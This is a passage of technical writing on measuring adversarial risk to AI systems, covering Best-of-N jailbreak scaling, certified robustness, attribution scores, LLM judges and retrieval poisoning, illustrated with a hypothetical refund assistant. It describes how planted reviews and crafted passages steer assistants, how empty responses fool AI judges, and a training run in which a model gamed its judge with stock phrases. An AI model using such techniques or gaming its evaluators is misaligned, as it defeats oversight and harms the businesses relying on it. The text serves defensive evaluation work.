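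Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the differences between cases with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the share of cases in which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

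where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and the fraction does not depend on $N$. The share of cases that survive therefore shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of survivors by $10^{-0.4}$, or about 0.40. If 30% of cases survive 100 attempts, about 12% will survive 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula with three jailbreak methods, two models and 159 harmful requests. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which estimates each request's success rate from its own 100 attempts and projects it forward, was off by 12 points. This method assumes that if all 100 attempts at a request failed, no attempt can ever succeed. But 100 failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about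 3%, and at that rate at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

The best search method can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write attacks did better on the first attempt than a program that randomly changed letters and capitals. By 15 attempts the random program was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. A tester who compared them on one attempt each would have discarded the random program, even though it was the more dangerous of the two.

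Making many attempts also magnifies the effect of scoring errors. If an automatic judge wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless answers as a success, on average, then 1,000 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. The random program's attacks on Llama-3.1-8B had a success rate after 1,000 attempts of 98% according to one judge and 88% according to another. Nasr and colleagues had a similar problem when their search began to raise its score by repeating a string many times, so they checked all their attacks by hand.

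An attack therefore gives a valid bound only if the attacker could have made the change and it really altered the decision. The refund assistant, for example, must have made a payment, not just promised one. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to software that tries to prove properties of neural networks. A program that reports a counterexample must supply the input, and the organisers run it themselves. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the stated limits, so in principle one program could score for proving a property and another for refuting it. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the limits exactly.

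### Certificates from vote margins

A certificate has to cover attacks that nobody has thought of, so it needs a limit on what each input can do. Voting provides one. Suppose an assistant has ten inputs, judges each one separately and takes the most common answer. Seven votes say "refuse", two say "refund" and one says "store credit". As with the shop's eleven past cases, the worst an attacker with $k$ inputs can do is move $k$ votes from the leader to the runner-up. With $V_1$ and $V_2$ for their votes, the decision stands if

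$$V_1 - k > V_2 + k, \quad\text{or}\quad V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1.$$

With two corrupted inputs, "refuse" still wins 5 votes to 4, but with three, "refund" wins 5 to 4. The certified budget is therefore two. The proof doesn't depend on what the corrupted inputs contain, so it covers whole paragraphs of injected instructions as well as small edits. The minimum flip budget is exactly three if one corrupted input is always enough to control one vote, and may be higher if some inputs are harder to control.

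Ties matter when the lead is an even number. With votes of 6 and 2, two corrupted inputs produce a 4–4 tie, so the certified budget is two if a tie preserves the original answer and one if it doesn't. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) includes the tie-breaking rule in its version of the theorem, where each vote comes from a model trained on a separate part of the data. It also fixes the random choices in training, because the proof requires each vote to depend only on its own part of the data.

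The assistant must judge each input separately for the vote margin to prove a bound. If the model reads all ten in one prompt, a single corrupted input can change how it interprets the other nine. Certified retrieval systems share the main drawback of separate judging, which is that no vote can combine facts from different inputs. For example, if the number of days is on one help page and the rule for when the count starts is on another, no single vote can use both.

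The voters also need different inputs. Maloyan had a committee of seven models judge the same text, which cut the attack success rate from 74% with one judge to 19%. But one corrupted text reaches all seven models, so even a unanimous vote has a certified budget of zero.

Some changes to an output are harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes protection against any change from protection against one particular harmful output. Suppose the ten votes are 4 for "refuse", 4 for "store credit", 2 for "ask for a photograph" and none for "refund", and the shop breaks the tie in favour of refusal. One corrupted input can turn the refusal into store credit, but "refund" has to overtake all three other answers. With three corrupted inputs it can only tie for first, at 3 votes, and with four it can win by 4 votes to 2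 for each of the others. If a tie never leads to a refund, the certified budget is zero corrupted inputs against any change and three against a refund.

### Randomized smoothing

Vote margins count corrupted inputs. Randomized smoothing instead covers small changes to a single input that consists of numbers, such as an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$. To classify an input $x$, $g$ adds random noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. If the leading answer has probability at least $p_A$ under this noise and every other answer has at most $p_B$, then no change to $x$ shorter than

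$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

can change the answer of $g$. Length here means ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.

The proof is easiest to follow with two possible answers, where $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies get the answer "cat".

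1. The attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance.
2. Many different classifiers would answer "cat" for 90% of the original cloud. The most vulnerable of them has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, with the other 10% of the cloud beyond it.
3. For a Gaussian cloud, that boundary is $\Phi^{-1}(0.90) = 1.28$ standard deviations from the centre.
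4. After the move, this classifier answers "cat" with probability $\Phi(1.28 - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $1.28\sigma$, or 0.64.

Every other classifier with the same 90% does at least as well, so the certificate holds without any assumption about how $f$ works. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

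The certificate assumes that the attacker's change is shorter than $R$ and that the system uses $g$, because the original classifier $f$ gets no guarantee. It can also be wrong, since $p_A$ is estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this took 110 seconds per image. Using fewer copies lowers the maximum radius that can be certified. At that error rate, 200 copies can certify at most $1.83\sigma$ even if they all get the same answer, compared with $3.81\sigma$ for 100,000 copies.

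Protection against larger changes also costs accuracy, as the ImageNet results show.

| Radius | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 is small. It lets an attacker change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each, out of 255.

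This kind of certificate is much less useful for text. Even if the analyst adds the noise to the embeddings, a pasted paragraph changes them by more than any practical radius. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that smoothing fits the components that process images, while certifying how a whole model follows instructions remains difficult. Random deletion may suit text better. Levine and Feizi describe their earlier method, which blanks out random pixels instead of adding noise and certifies the median ImageNet image against changes to 16 pixels. The attacker's budget there is the number of pixels changed, and for text it could be the number of words or passages.

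### Where certificates mislead

The most common problem is probably a reach that leaves out the channel the attacker actually uses. The shop could correctly prove that no two planted reviews can change a refusal, but a customer could still get the refund through the note. Similarly, *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes changes to images that are hard to see but larger than the certified radius. In one example, a smoothed classifier mislabelled the altered image and gave it a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. The certificate was valid because small further changes would not have altered the wrong label, so a large radius is not evidence that an answer is correct.

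A vote-margin certificate can show that an attacker did not change the answer, but it cannot show that the answer is correct. Suppose the votes are 7, 2 and 1, and the attacker has corrupted at most two inputs. The original inputs would have given the same answer, because changing two votes cannot close a gap of five. But if the seven votes come from honest help pages that are out of date, the answer is wrong with or without an attacker. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues count a case towards certified accuracy only if the answer is both certified and correct.

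The proof may also describe a slightly different system from the one in use. Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the order and precision of a calculation can change the answer. In single precision, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 0 instead of 1. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to find inputs that broke supposedly proven claims about an ordinary network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect a particular computer's rounding behaviour and change their answers on that computer. These networks misled every verification program tested. Only someone who supplies or alters the model can plant such behaviour, so this second attack matters more to a shop that buys its assistant than to one worried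 about its customers.

### Reporting the gap

Programs in the verification competition can return a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong result loses 150. Reports on AI decisions could use the same three categories, with a fourth for cases that the system gets wrong before any attack. This table uses invented figures for 100 late refund requests.

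| Planted reviews | Wrong without an attack | Proven to hold | Flipped by an attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 70 | 9 | 15 |
| 2 | 6 | 52 | 17 | 25 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 | 26 | 47 |

With two reviews, an attacker can flip at least 17 and at most 42 of the correct refusals. Counting the 25 undecided requests as safe would repeat the mistake of the economic studies that treated a failed search as proof of robustness.

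The undecided share often grows with the budget, as it does here. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports this pattern for networks that outline objects in photographs of pets. It attributes the pattern partly to certificates that are tight only for small changes and partly to attacks that may miss the worst case. A wide gap therefore doesn't show how much is due to a weak attack and how much to a loose certificate. The analyst has to try a stronger attack and a tighter certificate to see which narrows the gap.

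Attacks and certificates must also be compared on the same cases and with the same attacker reach. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports gaps of up to 30 percentage points between certified accuracy and resistance to actual attacks, but notes that the two figures have different denominators. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 cases right, attacks flip 8 of those 80, and certificates cover 60. Resistance to attacks is then 90% of the 80 correct cases, while certified accuracy is 60% of all 100, a gap of 30 points. As shares of all 100 cases, the figures are 72% and 60%, a gap of 12 points.

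The paper's attacks and certificates also use different distances. The attack limit applies to each feature separately, while the certificate limits the total straight-line distance. An attacker who may change each of 100 features by 0.1 can move the input a total distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1.0$, ten times as far as a certificate with a radius of 0.1 covers. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) makes a similar comparison on images and finds that the gap between attack and certificate results widens for large changes, which it attributes to this mismatch. When the distances differ in this way, the two results don't bracket the worst case, because the certificate doesn't cover every change the attacker may make.

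## Testing whether a score predicts successful attacks

Attacks and certificates require a lot of computing, and a tester may have to run them on every input in every case. Attribution scores from ordinary runs require much less. If attacks usually succeeded through the inputs with the highest scores, a tester could attack those first and perhaps skip the rest. A few simple models show when to expect attacks to succeed through those inputs.

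### When the rankings agree

Suppose the score is a weighted sum, $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and the attacker can move input $i$ by at most $r_i$ in either direction. Write $m_i$ for the input's average value in normal use. If random ordinary values replace absent inputs, its Shapley value and its leverage are

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - m_i), \qquad L_i = |w_i|\,r_i.$$

The gradient for input $i$ is $w_i$, so ranking inputs by the size of their gradients gives the same order as leverage if the attacker has the same range for every input. Shapley values reliably give that order only if each range is proportional to the input's current distance from its average. There is little reason to expect either condition to hold, because the attacker's ranges depend on permissions and file formats, not on the model's weights.

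For example, an input with weight 5 and a range of 0.1 has a leverage of 0.5, while one with weight 1 and a range of 3 has a leverage of 3. The first input's gradient is five times as large, but an attacker can move the output six times as far through the second. If the second input is at its average, its Shapley value is zero, but its leverage is still 3.

In a linear model, multiplying each gradient by the attacker's range solves the problem. Rules with thresholds are harder to handle, even when every input has the same range. One example uses five yes-or-no inputs and three rules for combining them.

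| Rule for a "yes" | Shapley value of each input | Banzhaf index of each input | Inputs needed to turn all-no into "yes" | Inputs needed to turn all-yes into "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one says yes | 1/5 | 1/16 | 1 | 5 |
| A majority says yes | 1/5 | 3/8 | 3 | 3 |
| All say yes | 1/5 | 1/16 | 5 | 1 |

Each input has a Shapley value of 1/5 under all three rules, because the inputs are interchangeable and their values must add up to 1. The Banzhaf index is the probability that an input is decisive when the others are fair coin flips. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) cites a theorem that a voter's Shapley value is the average of this probability over all possible biases of the coin. If each input says yes with probability $p$, an input is decisive under the "any one" rule when the other four say no, which has probability $(1-p)^4$. Under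 the "all" rule the probability is $p^4$. Both average to 1/5. The Banzhaf index is different for majority voting, but it is the same for "any one" and "all", even though their flip budgets are 1 and 5.

Equal power for every voter is a natural requirement for an election, and *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (2026) studies which sizes of electorate allow it. All three rules in the table give the inputs equal power, so knowing that the inputs have equal power does not help predict how many of them an attacker must control.

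Shapley values can even favour inputs that are no use to an attacker. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a classifier with three binary features and four classes (0 to 3). If feature 1 is 1, the class is always 1. If feature 1 is 0, the class is 0, 2 or 3, depending on the other two features. For the input (1, 0, 0), changing feature 1 always changes the class, while changing only features 2 and 3 never does. Yet the Shapley values, computed by averaging the class number over all combinations, are −1/24, −4/24 and −7/24 for features 1, 2 and 3, so feature 3 appears seven times as important as feature 1.

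That example depends heavily on its choice of output, which treats class labels as quantities. If the output is instead 1 for class 1 and 0 for any other class, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2 and the other two have zero, which is what a security team would want. But choosing a better output doesn't always fix the problem. Huang and Marques-Silva cite earlier counterexamples in which the classifier's output was already yes or no.

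### Groups of inputs and the direction of the attack

Adding up the effects of individual changes can overestimate or underestimate their joint effect. Suppose 101 voters each choose yes or no by flipping a fair coin, and the majority wins. One voter is decisive only when the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time, so fixing one vote at yes raises the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 54%. If an attacker fixes 11 votes, "yes" needs only 40 of the remaining 90, and its chance rises to about 88%. Multiplying the effect of one vote by 11 gives 94%, which is too high. In the regression with two distant points, adding up the individual effects gave only about a hundredth of the true joint effect.

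Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s because networked computers sometimes need to agree on a random bit even when a few of them cheat. Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, proposed voting schemes that withstand cheating significantly better than majority voting. Kahn, Kalai and Linial, in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, limited such improvements by proving that any rule that combines $n$ independent yes-or-no votes and makes both outcomes equally likely has a small group of voters who can almost always decide the result.

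According to the lecture notes *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025), bribing about $\sqrt{n}$ of $n$ voters is enough to bias a majority vote. For any voting rule, bribing a number proportional to $n/\log n$ is enough, and the most resistant rule known requires about $n/(\log n)^2$. These results leave out constant factors and describe very large $n$, so they are of little use for an assistant that reads five passages. They do show that, with many independent inputs, a low score for every single input is no evidence that a small group of inputs cannot sway the decision.

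The attacker's goal matters more when inputs can take many values. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) discusses a rule with $n$ inputs, each taking one of $n$ equally likely values, that answers "yes" unless some input is 0. With 100 inputs, the answer is "yes" 37% of the time. Each input is decisive whenever the other 99 are all nonzero, which also happens 37% of the time. An attacker who wants a "no" can force it by setting one input to 0. An attacker who wants a "yes" and controls ten inputs raises its chance only to 40%, because the other 90 must still be nonzero. A score based on how often an input is decisive would be the same for both attackers.

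Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani prove that a small group can always force at least one of the two answers, however many values the inputs can take. Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, gives a shorter proof with a smaller group. ChatGPT produced that proof after Friedgut suggested which tools to use. Neither theorem guarantees that the attacker can choose which answer to force. A test of the refund assistant should therefore count only changes from refusal to payment, and the scores it compares should measure influence toward payment.

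These models also assume that the inputs vary independently. Häggström and colleagues consider an electorate in which everyone always votes the same way. With three or more voters, no single vote is ever decisive, yet each correlates perfectly with the result. A voter whose vote doesn't count can also show a strong correlation just by always backing the expected winner. An easy check for any score is therefore to add an input that the software discards before the model runs. That input has zero leverage, so a high score for it reflects correlation.

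### Designing the test

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the best-known scores, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result applies to methods whose scores add up to the model's output and combine linearly, when they are used on model classes as rich as neural networks. It doesn't establish how common such failures are, so each score still needs testing on the system in question. Bilodeau and colleagues add that, for a clearly defined task, running the model repeatedly can beat complex attribution methods, so the baselines should include direct trials.

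A fair test could go as follows.

1. Choose the cases, the attacker's goal and reach, and what counts as success, such as a payment.
2. Calculate every score on the clean system and save the results before any attack.
3. Attack each reachable input separately, with the same number of attempts and the same limit on length. The search must not use the scores.
4. Calculate the ranking accuracy. This is the probability that an input through which attacks succeeded has a higher score than one through which they failed, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5.
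5. Do the same for simple baselines, including write access, the decision margin and a few direct trials.
6. Repeat the comparison on cases and types of attack that played no part in choosing or tuning the score.

This table applies the steps to the refund assistant, with invented figures for 100 late requests. The attacker can write the note, post a review and alter the tracking message. An input counts as attackable if at least one refusal became a payment. The direct trials are ten edits per input, and the table gives the largest rise in the score from any one edit.

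| Input | Attribution score | Attacker can write to it | Largest rise in ten trials | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order record | 0.56 | No | 0 | 0 |
| System prompt | 0.30 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Staff help page | 0.12 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Customer review | 0.04 | Yes | 0.15 | 18 |
| Tracking message | 0.03 | Yes | 0.02 | 0 |
| Customer's note | 0.005 | Yes | 0.30 | 62 |

Attacks succeeded through two inputs and failed through four, which gives eight pairs of one successful and one failed input. The attribution score ranks only one pair correctly, the review above the tracking message, so its ranking accuracy is 1/8. Write access ranks six pairs correctly and ties on two. Each tie counts as half, so its accuracy is 7/8. The direct trials rank all eight pairs correctly.

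Most of that contrast comes from the three inputs that the attacker can't write to, which can be identified without a score. It is more useful to compare only the three writable inputs. Among these there are two pairs, and the attribution score gets one right, which is no better than guessing. A study that reports accuracy over all inputs can make a score look very bad, as here, or very good if the score is low for the inputs the attacker can't write to.

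Six inputs are also far too few. A random ranking would put both attackable inputs at the top one time in 15, so even the perfect result for the direct trials could be luck. Running 100 cases helps less than it seems, because the cases all share the same channels and permissions. To claim that a score works in general, a tester needs to try it on many different systems.

Direct trials are small attacks, which complicates their use as a baseline. If the ten edits come from the same search as the final attack, they are just its first ten attempts, so they should come from a different type of attack. Comparisons with scores that need as many runs of the model should also count the runs that the trials use.

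The decision margin may predict which cases attacks will succeed in, so it serves as a baseline for that prediction. It can't show which input to protect, because it is the same for every input in a case. A score that is high mainly in close cases would seem to predict successful attacks even if it only measured how close the decision was. Comparing inputs within the same case, or cases with similar margins, removes this effect.

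### Attacks that follow the score

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breach in the Shield*, offer some of the most direct evidence on scores and input changes, and their experiments also show how hard such evidence is to interpret. Their measure, first-order local influence or FI, starts from the gradient of $f$, which is minus the log-probability of the model's answer. A plain gradient depends on the units of the input. Recording brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 makes it 255 times smaller. FI avoids this by comparing the change in $f$ with the change in all the answer probabilities together:

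$$\mathrm{FI} = \nabla f^{\top} G^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

Here $G$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the answer probabilities change as the input changes.

For a yes-or-no decision, this correction gives every input with a nonzero gradient the same score, $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the model's answer. The late jacket's refusal has a probability of 0.90, so the order record and the note would both score 0.11. FI can rank inputs only if there are at least three possible answers.

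Dai and colleagues tested FI on multiple-choice questions about images, using the model Qwen-VL. They masked the ten image patches with the highest FI and measured the model's accuracy, then did the same with two scores based on ordinary gradients. On questions about recognising actions, accuracy was 0.81 without masking. It fell to 0.32 when they chose the patches by FI, but only to 0.66 and 0.78 when they used the other scores. Masking by FI reduced accuracy the most in four of the five categories of question.

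In this experiment, each score determined which patches its own attack masked. The results show that FI is good for choosing patches to mask, but they don't show what an attacker could do with the patches that FI rated low. A test of prediction would attack both high-rated and low-rated patches with the same search. Masking also only removes information, whereas an attacker who can paint over a patch has many more options. In the example that Dai and colleagues show, FI was highest around the objects in the picture, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect the model's dependence on those objects.

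The evidence from text is weaker. Dai and colleagues again used each score to pick the most sensitive 0.1% of dimensions, this time in the embedding of each prompt's first token, and attacked those. On the smallest of four models, attacking the dimensions picked by an ordinary gradient score cut accuracy on business questions to 0.002, compared with 0.110 for FI. On the largest, using FI lowered accuracy the most in all four subjects, but its lead over the next score was never more than 0.006, and most accuracies were close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Also, a customer who types a note can't adjust individual embedding dimensions.

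### Scores computed after the attack

A score that uses the attacked input can help to detect or explain an attack, but it can't forecast one. ContextCite's success at finding injected text falls into this category, as do the scores that *CausalArmor* calculates while an agent runs. The importance scores that Huang and colleagues build from adversarial examples have a related problem, because testing them against the same examples would be circular. (Their second version, based on the Banzhaf index, may be the better one for security. It gives each member of a five-feature set 1/16 of the set's weight instead of 1/5, and so favours the small sets that are cheapest to attack.)

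Measurements made after an attack can still explain why a forecast fails. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked whether attacks on image classifiers exploit accidents of one network's weights or patterns that the network learned from its data. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting points. If an altered image also changes the outputs of the other four, the attack has probably used a pattern in the data. If those outputs hardly change, they call the image an "adversarial bug".

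Crawford and colleagues measured the reaction as a fraction of the usual difference between two ordinary images with the labels in question. The fraction was below 0.05 for 51.4% of the successful examples from the weakest attack, which could change each pixel by 1 brightness level out of 255, but for only 0.1% when the attack could change pixels by up to 8 levels. Attribution scores from ordinary images describe the patterns a network normally uses, so they are probably a poor guide to bugs. They might therefore predict strong attacks better than weak ones, but Crawford and colleagues did not test attribution scores.

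Their results are also a reason to test at several budgets. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights, raised accuracy under the weakest attack from 66.5% to 79.1%, mainly by removing bugs. Under the attack with 8 levels, accuracy was below 1% with or without the method. A tester who used only the weakest attack would have ranked the network trained with this method clearly above the other, although a slightly stronger attacker would find them equally easy to fool.

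### Random noise in place of an attacker

A score that accurately predicts errors under random changes could entirely miss some errors that a search would find. Testers may still prefer random changes because they take less compute than a search. Crawford and colleagues created examples that fooled one network and not the others, then applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes. About 86% of these examples went back to the correct label, compared with 4.5% of examples from a standard attack. The examples that fooled only one network seem to occupy small regions that random changes easily leave and presumably seldom enter.

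Dai and colleagues found a similar gap when they set some of a language model's weights to zero. Zeroing a random 5% of the weights hardly affected its answers to geography questions, but zeroing the 1% with the highest FI reduced its accuracy to below chance. Few attackers can edit a model's weights, but the result is still relevant because someone who had tested only random weights would have concluded that the model was robust.

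### Evidence from AI judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade answers. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and replies yes or no. When developers use these grades as the reward for training another model, that model controls only the response.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in such judges when a training run collapsed. The model in training had begun to produce short stock phrases with no solution in them, and the judge kept accepting them. Training had worked like an adaptive search with a very large number of attempts, though nobody had planned an attack. Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty responses, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or a generic opening phrase, on five sets of questions. None of these responses contained a solution, so every "yes" from a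 judge was an error.

They also measured how well most of the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. This measures performance on clean inputs and is not an attribution score, but a buyer might use such a figure to choose a judge.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one set of questions |
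|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Omni-Judge | 0.81 | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.73 | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |

Across these eight judges, agreement with people barely predicted resistance to empty responses, with a rank correlation of only about 0.1. With so few judges, a moderate relationship could still exist, but Qwen2.5-72B shows how badly the prediction can fail. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may accept far fewer empty responses.

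The ranking also depends on whether it uses the average or the maximum. General-Verifier accepted fewer empty responses on average than Qwen2.5-7B, but it accepted one phrase on 87% of the problems in a competition mathematics set.

Zhao and colleagues repaired the weakness by adding 20,000 examples to a judge's training data, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled as wrong. They excluded the ten test responses from these examples. The smaller of the two repaired judges accepted 0.1% of empty responses on average and 2.9% at worst, and its agreement with people was 0.90. The opening phrases in the test were the same type of attack as the added examples, but the blanks and punctuation marks were a new type. Searching for attacks that fool the repaired judge would be a harder test, since the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had resisted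 fixed lists.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts was not a reliable defence. It lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. All five verdicts were based on the same input, as were those of the seven-model committee.

Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt did more. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero, because the judge could then only compare the response with the reference answer. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The attacker controls the response but not the question, so the leverage of one input can depend heavily on another that the attacker doesn't control. A tester should therefore repeat the attacks after any change to the prompt, even to parts that outsiders can't write.

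## Retrieved documents

An AI judge reads every response it receives, but a document in a store has no effect until a search selects it. An attacker who works through retrieved documents therefore has to succeed twice. The planted document $d$ must be among the passages the model reads, and it must then change the answer:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{model reads } d) \times P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{model reads } d)$$

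Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, measured both factors in one experiment. They hid ten passages disparaging Harry Potter in the text of the seven novels, loaded the books into an open-source chat program and asked it 20 questions about the character. A planted passage was among the three that the model read for 13 of the questions, so the first factor was 65%. Seven answers turned negative. If the planted passages caused all seven, the second factor was 7/13, or 54%, and the product was 35%. Without the extra text that raised their ranking, the same remarks reached the model for only one question.

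Pasting a hostile passage straight into the prompt measures how much it changes the system's decision once retrieved, but not how likely it is to be retrieved. Inspecting search results alone measures only that likelihood. Multiplying the highest figures from the two tests can overstate the danger if they come from different documents, because text that raises a document's rank takes up space and may make the document less convincing.

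### Why attribution misses a document that isn't there yet

Suppose the refund assistant answers a question from five staff pages. Every attribution score for those pages, whether a leave-one-out difference, a Shapley value or a ContextCite weight, comes from running the model on subsets of the five, of which there are 32. Two assistants that answer identically on all 32 subsets therefore get identical scores, even if one gives staff pages priority over customer reviews and the other follows whichever passage has the latest date. A review posted tomorrow can reverse the second assistant's answer but not the first's, and no computation on today's five pages would reveal that difference.

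A planted review that takes one of the five places pushes out a staff page, and that page's leave-one-out score estimates the effect of losing it. The score does not estimate the effect of the review itself. To measure that, the analyst has to treat the place in the prompt as the input and put test documents into it. Whether an attacker could get a document into that place depends on the search system.

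### Getting a document into the prompt

Many search systems use an embedding model to turn the question and every passage into vectors, then return the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. Some measure similarity by the dot product of the question vector $q$ and the passage vector $p$,

$$q \cdot p = \|q\|\,\|p\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Others use only the cosine. With the dot product, a passage with a very long vector can rank highly for any question less than 90° away from it.

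Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked nine embedding models on a collection of 8.8 million web passages. Their attacker can't read the collection but knows the embedding model, which is realistic for the many systems that use open-source ones. The number of passages the attacker must add depends heavily on how varied the targeted questions are.

| Questions the attacker targets | Planted passages | Result |
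|---|---|---|
| One known question | 1 | First place every time |
| Unseen questions about one subject | 10 | In the top ten for over half the questions on six of the nine models |
| Unseen questions about anything | 100 | In the top ten for 5% to 20% of questions on most models |

One passage can be close to all the questions on a subject but not to all the questions people ask. To see why, suppose the question vectors all have length 1 and the average cosine between two of them is $c$. With many questions, a passage vector pointing towards their average has an average cosine of about $\sqrt{c}$ with them, which is the highest possible. This is 0.80 for questions about one subject, where $c$ might be 0.64, but only 0.30 for mixed questions, where $c$ might be 0.09.

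The share of the collection that an attacker controls is almost useless as a budget here. In another test, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and added ten advertisements for it to the collection. Plain advertisements never reached the top ten results for questions about buying a phone, but ten crafted ones did for 76% of the questions. Passages about the iPhone reached the top ten about as often, and the collection had roughly 115,000 of them.

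**Dot-product embedding models were more vulnerable than cosine models.** With Contriever, a dot-product model, one planted passage reached the top ten results for every unseen question on its subject. Many earlier studies attacked Contriever, so they probably overstated how easily an attacker can get a document retrieved by a typical system.

Cosine models also differed in how easy they were to attack. Some place all texts in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated texts have a high cosine, a property called anisotropy. If texts were spread evenly in 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random ones would typically be around $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that models with a narrower cone were easier to attack, but they present this as a correlation across a few models and leave the cause open. It isn't obvious, because in a narrow cone the genuine passages are also close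 to every question, and the planted passage has to outrank them.

They also simulated an ideal attack by placing a vector at the centre of the sample questions, without looking for text that would produce it. On every model, the real attack achieved most of the ideal one's success. A defender could run the same simulation to estimate how exposed a subject is, using only the embedding model, the stored passages and some typical questions. The estimate does not guarantee an upper limit on the damage, because the centre is not always the most damaging position.

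In spaces with many dimensions, a few items, called hubs, are close neighbours of a very large number of others. Counting the hubs in ordinary data can greatly underestimate the risk, because an attacker can create much stronger ones. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, studied a system that finds images from captions. The natural hub that came up most often was the top result for 102 of 25,000 captions. An image crafted using a sample of 100 captions was the top result for more than 21,000.

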